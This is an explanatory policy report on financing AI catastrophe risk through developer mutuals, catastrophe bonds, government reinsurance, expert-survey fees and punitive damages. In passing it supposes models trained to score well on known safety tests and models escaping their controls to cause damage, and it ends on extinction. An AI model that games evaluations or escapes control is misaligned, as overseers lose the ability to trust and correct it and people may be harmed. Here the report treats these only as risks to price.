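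A mutual would probably be cheaper than a joint underwriting association only if it passed a large part of its risk to diversified reinsurers, or if its members accepted a low return on their capital. Trout predicts that a mutual would charge much less. The mutual would return its surplus, but all of its capital would support closely related risks. An association's members would also insure houses, cars and factories, so the same capital could support other business. In the earlier example, this kind of diversification reduced the price of a layer from $9m to $2.6m.

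The mutual's limit would still be small compared with the losses from the worst possible disasters. For losses too large for private insurers, Trout (2024) proposes a government program that would charge developers directly.

### Objections

A mutual could badly misprice the risk, for the reasons Schwarcz and Wolff give in their criticism of cyber insurance. Trout replies that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they have thought of them. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, whereas many property insurers had not realised their policies covered businesses closed by a pandemic. Trout therefore suggests requiring the new insurer to search systematically for threats nobody has considered.

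Insurers have also made dangerous products look safe. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI website, describes how insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis without properly assessing them. The guarantees raised the securities' credit standing and made them easier to sell. A policy from a careless AI mutual could likewise reassure governments and customers about a model that nobody had examined properly.

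If founders are too optimistic about the risk, a mutual they control may set premiums too low. Trout relies on the rating requirement to prevent this. Independent directors would provide a further check, as would reinsurers that refused to accept a low price. A joint underwriting association would understand the technology less well, but developers would not be setting their own premiums.

Members might also go easy on one another. The nuclear industry's self-regulator helped remove executives who ignored safety warnings, but operators have also protected their shared reputation at the public's expense. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Trout uses this episode to show how strongly operators influenced one another, but it also shows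 that a group may prefer to hide a problem to protect its reputation.

Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, whereas most American nuclear utilities had regional monopolies when they created their self-regulator. A developer might therefore use the mutual's inspections to delay a rival's model or learn its secrets. The mutual would need inspectors who could keep information from its own board, and a clear exemption from competition law for safety decisions.

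Compulsory insurance could also create a powerful lobby against liability, since every new kind of claim would cost the insurer money. Trout replies that lawyers for victims lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that the insurance lobby had much influence. But those reforms involved a large insurance industry with varied interests, while an AI mutual would represent only a few wealthy companies, all of which would pay more for cover if liability expanded.

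Under negligence law, a developer is often not liable if it follows normal industry practice. A monopoly insurer might therefore oppose research that raised the standard, because its customers would become liable for failing to meet it. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay for an accident even if the developer had followed normal practice, so preventing the accident would save the insurer money.

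Some critics fear that governments would leave safety to the mutual and never build their own expertise. Trout answers that private and public regulation can support each other, as when insurers tested airbags and then lobbied for a law. He grants that the question needs a separate paper. The nuclear example supports both sides, because the industry's self-regulator could take its warnings to a federal agency that had the power to close plants. Without a similar agency for AI, a mutual would have no regulator to appeal to if its largest member refused to cooperate.

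The burden on smaller developers is easier to limit. The narrow mandate covers only the few companies at the frontier, and Trout suggests that if it were extended, the required cover could depend on how much business a developer does. That would help with cost, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company with a very capable model could cause as much harm as a large one. The ban on captives would also help smaller companies, because the largest developers would have to join the same insurer as them instead of leaving them to find cover alone.

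### What the law requires so far

California's main law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use, but it does not require insurance. As Schwarcz and Wolff explain, the governor signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed S.B. 1047, which had focused more on liability. S.B. 53 limits financial penalties to $1m, whereas a developer that had to buy $2bn of cover at 6% would pay $120m every year.

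An insurer could still use the reports to see what a developer had promised to do, and could make those promises conditions of the policy. But a published report may leave out the test results and security details that an underwriter needs most.

Several proposals would rely on private auditors instead of insurers. The state would set safety goals and license independent organisations to check whether developers met them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose their own auditors, who would therefore have a reason to please them. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it approved an unsafe developer.

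Pressure from customers does less to correct auditors' conflict of interest in AI than in other industries. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories for serious tests because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. But a rogue AI model could attack a company that had never used it, as an article in AI Frontiers points out. The article presents American car insurers, which fund an institute that studies road safety, as a better example. This argument favours an outside insurer more than a mutual, because a mutual's capital would come from the developers it was judging.

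An audit law such as Illinois's would be most useful to underwriters if they could read the full report, question the auditor and require a new audit before a major release. They could then compare developers on the same evidence, and reinsurers would not have to rely entirely on the mutual's account of its own members. If underwriters saw only a certificate that a developer had passed, they would have no basis for charging one certified developer less than another.

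## Catastrophe bonds for AI

A mutual of AI developers would need outside money to pay its largest claims, and reinsurers might supply only part of it. Catastrophe bonds raise such money from hedge funds, pension funds and other investors. The insurance industry created them after Hurricane Andrew left it short of reinsurance in 1992, and sold the first in 1997, according to the Chicago Fed. Sponsors had sold $22bn of them in 2026 by late November, when investors held $67.6bn in total, according to the trade publication Artemis. Most of these bonds protect insurers against natural disasters. No AI developer appears to have issued or announced one for its own liability by the start of December, but a detailed proposal describes how a developer could do so.

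### How the money moves

Suppose an insurer wants $100m of earthquake cover for three years. The insurer, known as the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company with no other business. The SPV sells $100m of bonds to investors and holds their money in trust as collateral, in safe assets such as government debt. Each year the insurer pays the SPV a premium of, say, $6m. The SPV passes this on to investors as a coupon, along with the interest on the collateral.

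The contract defines a trigger, such as an earthquake of magnitude 7.0. If no such earthquake happens within three years, investors get their $100m back and have earned $18m for bearing the risk. If one happens, the SPV releases some or all of the collateral to the insurer, and investors lose that part of their principal.

An insurer with ordinary reinsurance depends on the reinsurer's ability to pay, whereas a bond's money is already in the trust. This would be especially valuable for AI, because a failure that hit thousands of policies could weaken many reinsurers at once. But this protection is expensive. In the earlier example, a reinsurer could support five unrelated $100m layers with $100m of capital, whereas five bonds would need $500m of collateral. Investors can still spread their risk by holding many different bonds, so they don't have to charge as much as a reinsurer that covered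 only one layer. Trout and colleagues nonetheless attribute the bonds' tiny share of the cyber market to the cost of full collateral.

Bonds also last longer than the usual one-year reinsurance treaty. About 60% of catastrophe bonds run for three years, according to a Swiss Re executive quoted in Patria.cz's *Z okraje do mainstreamu*. A reinsurer that became nervous about AI could exclude it at the next renewal, but bond investors could not withdraw their money before the bond matured. However, investors would be covering models that did not exist when they bought the bond. They would charge for that uncertainty or insist on limiting the cover to named models.

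How quickly a bond pays depends on its trigger. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) suggest that large AI incidents might lead to a market in such bonds, and note that they can provide money quickly after a disaster. They also cite the CrowdStrike failure as a reminder that a trigger based on measurements can fail to match the actual loss, a problem known as basis risk.

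### Reti and Weil's proposal

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds directly rather than through an insurer. Weil is a law professor. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk (AI Frontiers, *Daniel Reti*), so he could profit from such a market.

Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rises or falls with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits before investors would buy the bonds. Governments could also require a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of a licence.

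Reti and Weil estimate that investors would lose an average of 2% of their principal a year. They add a risk charge of four to six times that expected loss, which brings the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m total would support roughly $350m to $500m of cover.

The division is correct, but the formula gives a higher coupon than the multiples from past bonds would. Investors usually calculate a bond's multiple by dividing the whole coupon, excluding interest on the collateral, by the expected loss. By that definition, Reti and Weil's coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, compared with two to five times for the past bonds they cite. They expect investors to charge more for a new and poorly understood risk, which seems reasonable. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

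| Assumption | Coupon | Cover for $50m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reti and Weil's formula | 10% to 14% | $357m to $500m |
| Whole coupon is four to six times expected loss | 8% to 12% | $417m to $625m |
| Whole coupon is two to five times expected loss, as in past bonds | 4% to 10% | $500m to $1.25bn |
| Reti and Weil's formula, with an expected loss of 4% | 20% to 28% | $179m to $250m |

The 2% matters most, but it is only an estimate and is hard to improve with public data. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 30% to 62% a year across four databases, but warned against treating these figures as estimates of insurance losses, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

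The cover would also be small. If each developer had its own bond, its $10m would buy only $71m to $100m of cover. If all five shared one bond, a single accident could use up everyone's cover. Trout estimates that ordinary insurers might sell as much cover at a lower price, so a developer would probably buy that first and use a bond only for losses above it.

Even $500m is only a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement. It would cover 0.5% of the losses in a catastrophe with $100bn of direct damage, a scenario that Trout and colleagues consider. All the world's catastrophe bonds combined would not cover that damage in full. Reti and Weil describe their figure as a floor and think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years, helped by government mandates. At their prices, developers would then pay a total of $300m to $700m a year.

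### Three triggers for one grid attack

Suppose criminals use a developer's model to shut down part of the American power grid in March 2027. The blackout costs homes and businesses $4bn. Insurers pay only $1.2bn of this, partly because many cyber policies exclude infrastructure failures. In 2032 a court orders the developer to pay $600m in damages. The developer had sponsored a $400m bond to cover damages between $200m and $600m. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger, and each would give a different result.

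A bond triggered by a court award would pay the full $400m the developer needs, but not until 2032. A three-year bond would mature long before then, so the contract would have to let the SPV keep the collateral while the case continued, which investors dislike. The contract would also have to say whether a settlement counts as a trigger. If settlements don't count, a developer that settled for $600m in 2029 would receive nothing. If they do, the developer has little reason to resist an inflated claim between $200m and $600m, because investors would be paying.

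A bond triggered by a measurable event might pay an AI developer $400m if an AI-enabled attack cut power to more than two million customers for a day. Grid operators could confirm the blackout within days, though investigators might need months to establish the model's role, and the bond might pay by the end of 2027. But if 1.9 million customers lost power, it would pay nothing, even though the damage would be almost the same. And if a court later found that the developer owed nothing, the developer could keep the $400m even though its model had helped cause the blackout.

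The third kind of trigger is an index of AI losses across the whole industry. Suppose the bond starts to pay when insured losses exceed $1bn and pays in full at $2bn. At $1.2bn it would pay a fifth of the full amount, or $80m, perhaps in 2028. An index of all economic losses would come closer to the real damage but would be much harder to measure. Any other developers that had bonds with the same trigger would also collect, even though they owed nothing.

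| Trigger | Year of payment | Amount | Gap between payment and need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | 2032 | $400m | None, if the case ends in a judgment |
| Measurable event | 2027 | $400m | A $400m windfall if the developer is not liable |
| Insured-loss index | 2028 | $80m | $320m too little |

In all three cases the SPV would normally pay the developer, and victims would receive money only when the developer paid them. If the developer went bankrupt in 2030, victims might have to share an early payment with its other creditors. Reti and Weil suggest a combination in which a measured technical failure moves the collateral into escrow, where it stays until a court confirms liability. This would protect the money and prevent a windfall, but victims would still have to wait until 2032.

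Leung and colleagues see a mismatch between a provider's failure and insured losses. The losses could be smaller or larger than one would expect from the failure. A provider might suspend a model as a precaution and cause few insured losses, while a model that gave wrong answers for months without anyone noticing could cause many.

### Whether the index would make developers safer

Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, because a safer developer would pay less for capital. They expect the scores to draw on work by evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could combine the results. The choice matters because a consortium run by developers would be scoring its own members. Credit ratings are also a worrying precedent, since before 2008 the agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage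 securities while taking fees from the banks that sold them.

Investors would give the index some protection against lenient scoring. They earn more when a developer scores badly and lose money if a good score hides a serious risk, so they have reason to challenge scores that seem too generous. But they could not easily check a model themselves. A developer could improve its score by training its models to do well on known tests or by adopting policies that look good on paper. The scorer would need to keep some tests secret and change them often, which would make it harder to explain to investors why a score had changed.

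There is a precedent for linking a catastrophe bond to prevention. In February 2025 the North Carolina Insurance Underwriting Association priced a $600m bond that rewarded measures to reduce damage before a disaster. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) reports that it was the first to do so, after several failed attempts. But an inspector can check whether a house has a stronger roof much more easily than whether an AI model will behave safely once released.

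The surcharge would also have to be large enough for a developer to care. If the safest developer paid 10% on $100m of cover and the most dangerous paid 14%, the difference would be $4m a year. Anthropic, with reported annualised revenue of $65bn, takes in that much in about half an hour. With $1bn of cover per developer, the difference would be $40m, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue. It would reach $800m if each of the five developers had $20bn of cover, but their bonds would then total $100bn, more than today's entire catastrophe bond market.

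The published score might therefore influence developers more than the coupon does. Business customers could use it to choose a supplier, insurers could use it in underwriting, and a regulator could set a minimum score for releasing a model. None of these uses requires a bond. A bond would mainly help by giving investors a financial stake in the score's accuracy. But an insurer can inspect a developer each year and refuse to renew its policy, while a worried bondholder can usually only sell.

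### What investors would want

Investors have recently become more willing to cover disasters that people cause. Artemis reported that in 2026 the insurer AXA XL obtained $67.5m of cover from the first American terrorism bond, which has an industry-loss trigger and runs for almost two years. In July the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should withstand the disruption from Anthropic's Mythos model because they pay out only for very large single events, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*.

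Liability risk has been harder to sell to investors. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, said he had worked on four or five "casualty sidecars", in which investors share an insurer's liability risks, in the previous year, and that only two came to market. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks*, he attributes the difficulty partly to uncertainty about extreme losses. Investors in a bond for AI developers would face the same uncertainty, with even less loss history to estimate from.

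Most current interest in catastrophe bonds for AI concerns data centres. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reported in April 2026 that Euler ILS Partners hoped to raise about $1bn to share an insurer's data-centre risks, with expected returns above 15%. An Aon executive predicted in the same article that the first data-centre catastrophe bond would be issued within a year. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reported that insurers were considering bonds of up to $1bn, mainly to cover earthquakes and hurricanes. By September, specialists still thought the market needed better models and standard contracts, according to newmoney's *Ομόλογα καταστροφών*. Such bonds would pay for damage to a building, but not for harm that a model running inside it caused to others. They could also compete with AI liability bonds for investors, since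 a single large site can be worth $20bn to $30bn.

Catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because earthquakes and storms have little effect on share prices. An AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall sharply. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Many investors would lose money on their shares and the bond at the same time, so they would want a higher coupon even if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

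Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Suppose an investor buys $10m of bonds and expects AI shares to fall by 30% after a catastrophe. To offset a total loss of principal, the investor would have to bet against about $33m of shares. If there were no catastrophe and the shares rose by 20% in a year, the bet would lose $6.7m, while the coupon would bring in at most $1.4m. The combined investment would therefore be mainly a bet against the AI industry. Options could limit the possible loss, but their cost would use up part of the coupon.

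Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because the trigger was vague, the courts were slow or they already owned too many technology shares. A fund considering a $10m purchase could not afford a long study of the developer, and it might suspect that the developer knew something alarming about an unreleased model. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, think this gap in knowledge limits how informative bond prices can be, and that investors would still need audits and underwriting to judge the risk.

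A successful sale would be ambiguous too, because investors might buy a bond whose trigger was so narrow that it would almost never be met. Comparing two developers' bonds with the same trigger, size and maturity would be more informative. The slow courts and the link to technology shares would affect both bonds about equally, so if one developer had to pay investors 14% and the other 10%, more of the difference would reflect what investors thought of each developer's safety.

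## Government reinsurance of AI losses

Private insurers, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds might together pay several billion dollars after an AI disaster. Most proposals rely on the government to cover much larger losses. Unlike a reinsurer, which has to hold money before a disaster, a government can borrow afterwards, so it could cover risks that no private company would accept. It could also charge too little for this cover, which would give developers less reason to be careful.

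### Stetler's three tiers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes a three-tier system for the United States. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Stetler prefers this to licensing rules that depend on predicting which models will be dangerous. The program would oversee developers by making safety practices a condition of insurance, and it would update those conditions as the technology changes. For example, it might require an outside test for dangerous capabilities before covering a new model.

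The conditions the government sets for reinsurance could be firmer than a private reinsurer's. An insurer that dislikes one private reinsurer's demands can look for another, but there is only one federal government. Companies would probably lobby over the criteria instead. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* reports that when the government asked for comments on a cyber program that might require certain security measures, several security companies recommended the kind of product they sell.

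Besides the nuclear and terrorism programs, Stetler draws on crop, flood and medical malpractice insurance. In American crop insurance, private companies sell the policies, while the federal government reinsures them and pays more than half of the average premium. Farmers who take the subsidy must follow rules that protect wetlands and easily eroded soil. This is a good precedent for attaching conditions to public money, but the subsidy gives farmers a strong reason to comply, whereas a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might give up a cheap premium to avoid a burdensome safety rule. The cover would therefore have to be compulsory.

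The federal flood program, which dates from 1968, insures homes only in communities that agree to regulate building on flood plains. It also passes part of its risk to private reinsurers. However, for decades it charged many owners of flood-prone houses much less than their risk justified. Congress voted in 2012 to raise those premiums, reversed much of the increase in 2014 after homeowners protested, and cancelled $16bn of the program's debt in 2017.

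Medical malpractice insurance offers a model for the industry pool. When insurers withdrew from that market in the 1970s, several states created funds that pay the part of an award above the limit of a doctor's own policy. Indiana's fund collects surcharges from doctors and hospitals, and state law caps the total award. Malpractice claims arrive every year, so administrators can use the claims data to adjust surcharges. Administrators of a pool for recurring AI losses could do the same, but their data would provide little information about the disasters in the federal tier.

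### A $20bn loss

Who pays for a loss under a three-tier system depends mostly on where the federal layer begins. In a hypothetical version, each developer's private policy pays the first $1bn of a loss and the industry pool pays the next $4bn. Above $5bn, the government pays 80% and the pool pays 20%. If one developer's model caused a $20bn loss, the private insurers would pay $1bn, the pool $7bn and the government $12bn. If five developers split the pool's share equally, each would owe $1.4bn.

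In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies) recommends starting the federal layer much higher. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI systems, sponsored the research. The paper takes its figures from a sketch by Trout and colleagues, which has about $500m of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The second column of the table assumes a $20bn pool.

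| Who pays for a $20bn loss | Federal layer starts at $5bn | Federal layer starts at $20.5bn |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| Developers' pool | $7bn | $19.5bn |
| Federal government | $12bn | $0 |

The higher starting point gives developers a much stronger reason to watch one another, because each of the five would owe $3.9bn. The higher starting point is also more likely to fail if some of them can't pay. A compromise would let them pay in instalments, as reactor operators may, while the Treasury advanced the money to victims.

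CSIS calls this a Price-Anderson structure and writes that the federal government backs the nuclear industry's layers of coverage. But for large reactors, Congress has promised no fixed sum above those layers. An AI program that promised a fixed sum would go further than the nuclear precedent.

### What the federal promise is worth

If the $20bn loss had a 1% annual chance, the first version would cost the government an average of $120m a year, or $24m per developer. A private reinsurer that had to hold the full $12bn, at a capital cost of 8%, would need another $960m a year, so its price would be nine times the government's expected cost.

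Supporters of public reinsurance can fairly call most of that $960m a saving, because the government can borrow the $12bn when needed and repay it over decades instead of keeping it idle. A critic could reply that taxpayers still bear the risk. They might have to find the $12bn during a recession caused by the same disaster, and a charge of $120m a year would include nothing for bearing that risk. A fair price probably lies between the two figures. Charging nothing in advance, as the terrorism program does, would be too little on either view.

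The calculation also depends on the 1% figure. At 5%, the expected cost would be $600m a year. A private reinsurer that guesses wrong loses its shareholders' money, which gives it a reason to guess carefully, but officials who underestimate the risk may have left office before anyone finds out.

### Fees set by a survey of experts

Trout designed a way to obtain the missing probability in his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks. The government would cover developers directly instead of reinsuring their insurers, so that the companies whose decisions create the risk pay the fee. Any developer that trained a model above a set amount of "effective compute" would have to take part and pay a fee for each such training run. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

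A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster. Experts inside and outside the industry would estimate the probability of each in a survey, repeated perhaps once a year. They might have to say how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a certain disaster within five years. If the agency put the harm at $200bn and the experts put the probability at 0.1%, the fee would be $200m. The fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey. A developer that had skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model.

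The estimates of harm could come partly from insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to create an AI version of the yearly exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. Estimated losses in one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, exceeded $240bn. Most insurers have to take part, and the terrorism program costs only $4m to $7m a year to run. Such exercises estimate how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, so they would complement Trout's survey without replacing it.

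Getting honest probabilities is harder. The government can't simply pay experts for being right, because a disaster with a 0.1% chance will probably not happen whether the estimate was good or bad. Trout therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

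information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. If 40% of respondents choose an answer that everyone predicted 25% would choose, its information score is ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. It is the sum, over all answers, of the actual share times ln(predicted share ÷ actual share). A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less.

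In the invented example below, every respondent made the same predictions, which earns each of them a prediction score of about –0.09.

| Chance of the disaster | Predicted share | Actual share | Information score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 50% | 30% | –0.51 | –0.60 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 25% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Above 1% | 25% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

At $10,000 a point, an expert who chose the middle answer would earn about $3,800, and one who chose the lowest would lose about $6,000. The government could also pay each expert a flat fee so that none of them would owe money.

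The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who has concluded that the risk is above 1% will suspect that other experts have seen similar evidence. She will therefore expect "above 1%" to be a more common answer than the average respondent predicts, so she expects to score best by giving it. This works only if she believes most of the others are answering honestly too.

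Trout argues that the survey would be cheaper than having the government inspect every developer, and would use more of what developers know. A developer could reveal that it thinks a risk is high without disclosing the secret test results behind that opinion. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing, although the studies he cites are consistent with the theory.

### Collusion and small panels

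Developers would have a reason to lie, because they pay the fee. Suppose the panel has 100 members, the government averages their answers, and the honest average is 0.1%. A developer that answered zero would lower the average by a hundredth and save $2m on a $200m fee. With only 20 members, the same lie would save it $10m. A bonus of a few thousand dollars is too small to offset either saving.

Trout suggests making the bonuses much larger or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second method is cheaper, but it could encourage developers to give falsely high answers to raise their rivals' fees. If the developer on the 100-member panel answered 1%, the average for everyone else would rise to 0.109%, and each rival would pay $18m more for the same training run. Using the median answer instead of the average would weaken manipulation in either direction.

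Developers might also agree to lie. If every respondent chose the lowest answer and predicted that everyone else would too, all of their scores would be zero. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, as in the table, honest respondents' scores also average zero. A pact among the whole panel would therefore lower the fees without reducing the panel's total bonuses. Trout's main defence is to fill most of the panel with independent experts, who pay no fees. He would also fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers.

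It may be hard to find enough independent experts. The survey would have to cover failures among interacting agents, for example, which very few people study full time, and some experts may hope for jobs or grants from developers. The theory also assumes that one person's answer hardly changes the share of experts who give each answer, which is less true of a small panel. In a panel of ten, one extra vote could raise an answer's share from 40% to 50% and its information score from 0.47 to 0.69, so an expert might gain by giving the most common answer.

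Trout would ban participants from polling experts just before the official survey, because if people already know the result, they will predict it correctly and honest answers will no longer be surprising. But respondents could still learn AI experts' views on catastrophe from surveys that researchers already publish. The government would also have to tell developers which risks had raised their fees, and next year's respondents would learn from that announcement.

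Even an honest panel could be wrong. The scoring compares experts with one another, so a danger that none of them had considered would not affect their scores or the fee. The survey is therefore better for gathering what developers and researchers already believe than for discovering the true risk.

The plan must also specify how far a developer can lower its own fee. If the fee depends only on compute, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one for a training run of the same size. Trout mentions individual fees, but the panel would then have to judge each developer separately, and outsiders know much less about a particular company's safeguards than about the technology in general. A fee based on compute could still discourage unnecessarily large training runs, and it would fall for everyone if better research reduced the danger.

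### Returning the fees to safety research

A developer that pays for such research would share the savings with all its rivals, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Trout proposes spending some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, a method in which the government adds more to projects that several contributors support. A project receives:

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

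If three developers give $1m each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9m, of which the government pays $6m. If one developer gives $3m and nobody else contributes, the project receives (√3)², or $3m, with no public money.

The subsidy is meant to make up for the benefit that each developer's contribution gives the others. If three developers would benefit equally from the research, each gets only a third of the value of a dollar it spends. But when all three have contributed the same amount, the subsidy turns an extra dollar from one of them into about three dollars for the project. That developer's third of the benefit is then roughly equal to the full benefit of one dollar of research, so it has about the right incentive to contribute.

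The method would also let developers direct public money to the projects they find most useful, so officials would have little need to judge the science. Developers would choose badly if they favoured research that reassured the panel over research that made models safer. They might also contribute nothing to safety research that would help the public but delay everyone's products.

A developer could cheat by secretly splitting its $3m among several companies, which would turn it into $9m with three companies and $30m with ten. Two developers could also support each other's favourite projects to collect more public money. Trout wants rules against both. With only a handful of large developers, fake contributors should be easy to detect, but trading favours would also be easy.

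Spending the fees on research would leave less money for victims. If developers paid $200m for each of ten training runs a year, the program would collect $2bn. The government could save that for a disaster, as Britain's terrorism reinsurer does with its premiums, or spend it on research to prevent one. Trout also describes his program as a Pigouvian tax, a tax on the harm an activity causes others. On that view, the fee serves its purpose when the developer pays it, and the government can borrow if it later has to compensate anyone.

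### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the catastrophe bond proposal, suggested in 2024 that courts could charge for uninsurable risks without a new program. When a smaller accident showed that a catastrophe could have happened, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

For example, a developer's model might have a 1% chance each year of escaping its controls and causing $10m of damage, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1tn disaster in a similar way. The disaster costs society $10m a year on average, but no developer could pay $1tn. To make the developer face that average cost, a court would have to add $1bn in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, which would also average $10m a year.

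Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they would be a hundred times. He also thinks courts' estimates would vary widely. If one jury in the example put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the award would rise to $10bn. He adds that the largest risks may show up in few smaller accidents, and that developers might spend the money on lawyers instead of safety.

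Weil's approach has advantages that Trout gives little weight. A court would examine what one developer did, with evidence from a real accident, while the survey asks experts to judge an industry in advance. The court would also punish a careless developer more than a careful one that used the same amount of compute. But even a revealing accident can lead to an award only if there is a victim who can sue. Nobody reported damage from the Hugging Face intrusion, so one of the clearest warnings so far might have led to no award. Large punitive damages would also encourage developers to conceal small accidents.

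The two approaches could be combined so that every developer pays a modest fee and those whose models had already escaped control pay higher damages. Weil has since argued in AI Frontiers for compulsory liability insurance. If a policy also covered punitive damages, the developer would pay a yearly premium instead of facing an uncertain future award. Some states don't allow insurance for punitive damages, so the law would have to permit it.

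### Whether the government should take the risk

The best argument for a public layer is that private cover is far too small. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in the *Hindustan Times*, reports that insurers specialising in AI think the largest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The chief executive of Testudo said that these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing a large unmet demand, but the small limits on current policies support his claim that supply is short.

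Government reinsurance could also help compensate victims. If a developer with $10bn in assets caused $50bn of harm, a public layer could pay victims the other $40bn. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a framework modelled on nuclear insurance, partly to ensure that victims receive compensation as the technology changes.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because ordinary policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But the promise of a backstop could add to charity hazard even in years without a disaster, and free public cover could also stop a private market from growing.

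Abraham and Sharkey's argument is stronger for ordinary AI mistakes than for a failure that hits thousands of companies. After two decades of growth, the cyber insurance market still could not cover a loss of that kind, which gives little reason to expect AI insurers to do better.

Taxpayers could still lose money on a public program, although FDD (2025) said that Congress could set up federal cyber reinsurance "at no risk to the taxpayer". Surcharges after a disaster might eventually recover all the money, but only if the companies that owe them are still in business and Congress is willing to collect. A cyber program could spread the bill across the customers of a whole insurance market, whereas a program financed by five AI developers could lose a fifth of its payers if one went bankrupt.

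Political pressure could distort the program from the beginning. Lloyd's wanted a narrow cyber backstop, though it was open to federal cover for infrastructure losses and state-backed attacks, which its own insurers were reluctant to insure. A society of corporate risk managers, who buy insurance, wanted the program to cover every sector. Lawfare treats the risk managers' request as a call for a subsidy that would make insurance cheaper. AI developers would have similar reasons to ask for a low loss threshold, a low fee and a broad definition of covered losses.

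The trigger would be difficult to define even without lobbying. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of foundation model failure qualifies, how large the total loss must be and who certifies it. That would reduce lawsuits over the trigger, but a program limited to model failures might exclude a disaster in which criminals misused a model that worked as intended.

Trout answers most of these objections by arguing that taxpayers already carry the risk of a bailout. This is a convincing reason to charge developers in advance, but a weaker reason to promise them cover, because the government could collect the same fee without promising to pay any developer's damages. A formal promise would give victims more certainty and might prevent a hurried rescue on worse terms. It could also make developers expect help above the program's limit, since a government that had already paid $100bn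 would find it hard to refuse the next $20bn.

CSIS recommends preparing a backstop now but introducing it in stages, after the government has collected data on AI incidents and identified which losses insurers no longer cover. That information would make the fee and the starting point less arbitrary. If a disaster came first, Congress would at least have a draft to work from.

### Losses that nobody could compensate

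Extinction is the extreme case of an uninsurable risk. Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, there would be nobody left to sue. There would also be no victims to receive money, no courts to award it and no government to borrow it, so a larger fund or a higher limit would not help.

Private insurers would have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction either, because they set premiums according to the claims they expect to pay and would never pay a claim for extinction. Their safety conditions might still reduce the risk if the failures that could cause extinction can also cause smaller accidents. An insurer with purely financial motives would ignore a failure that could cause extinction but no smaller accident.

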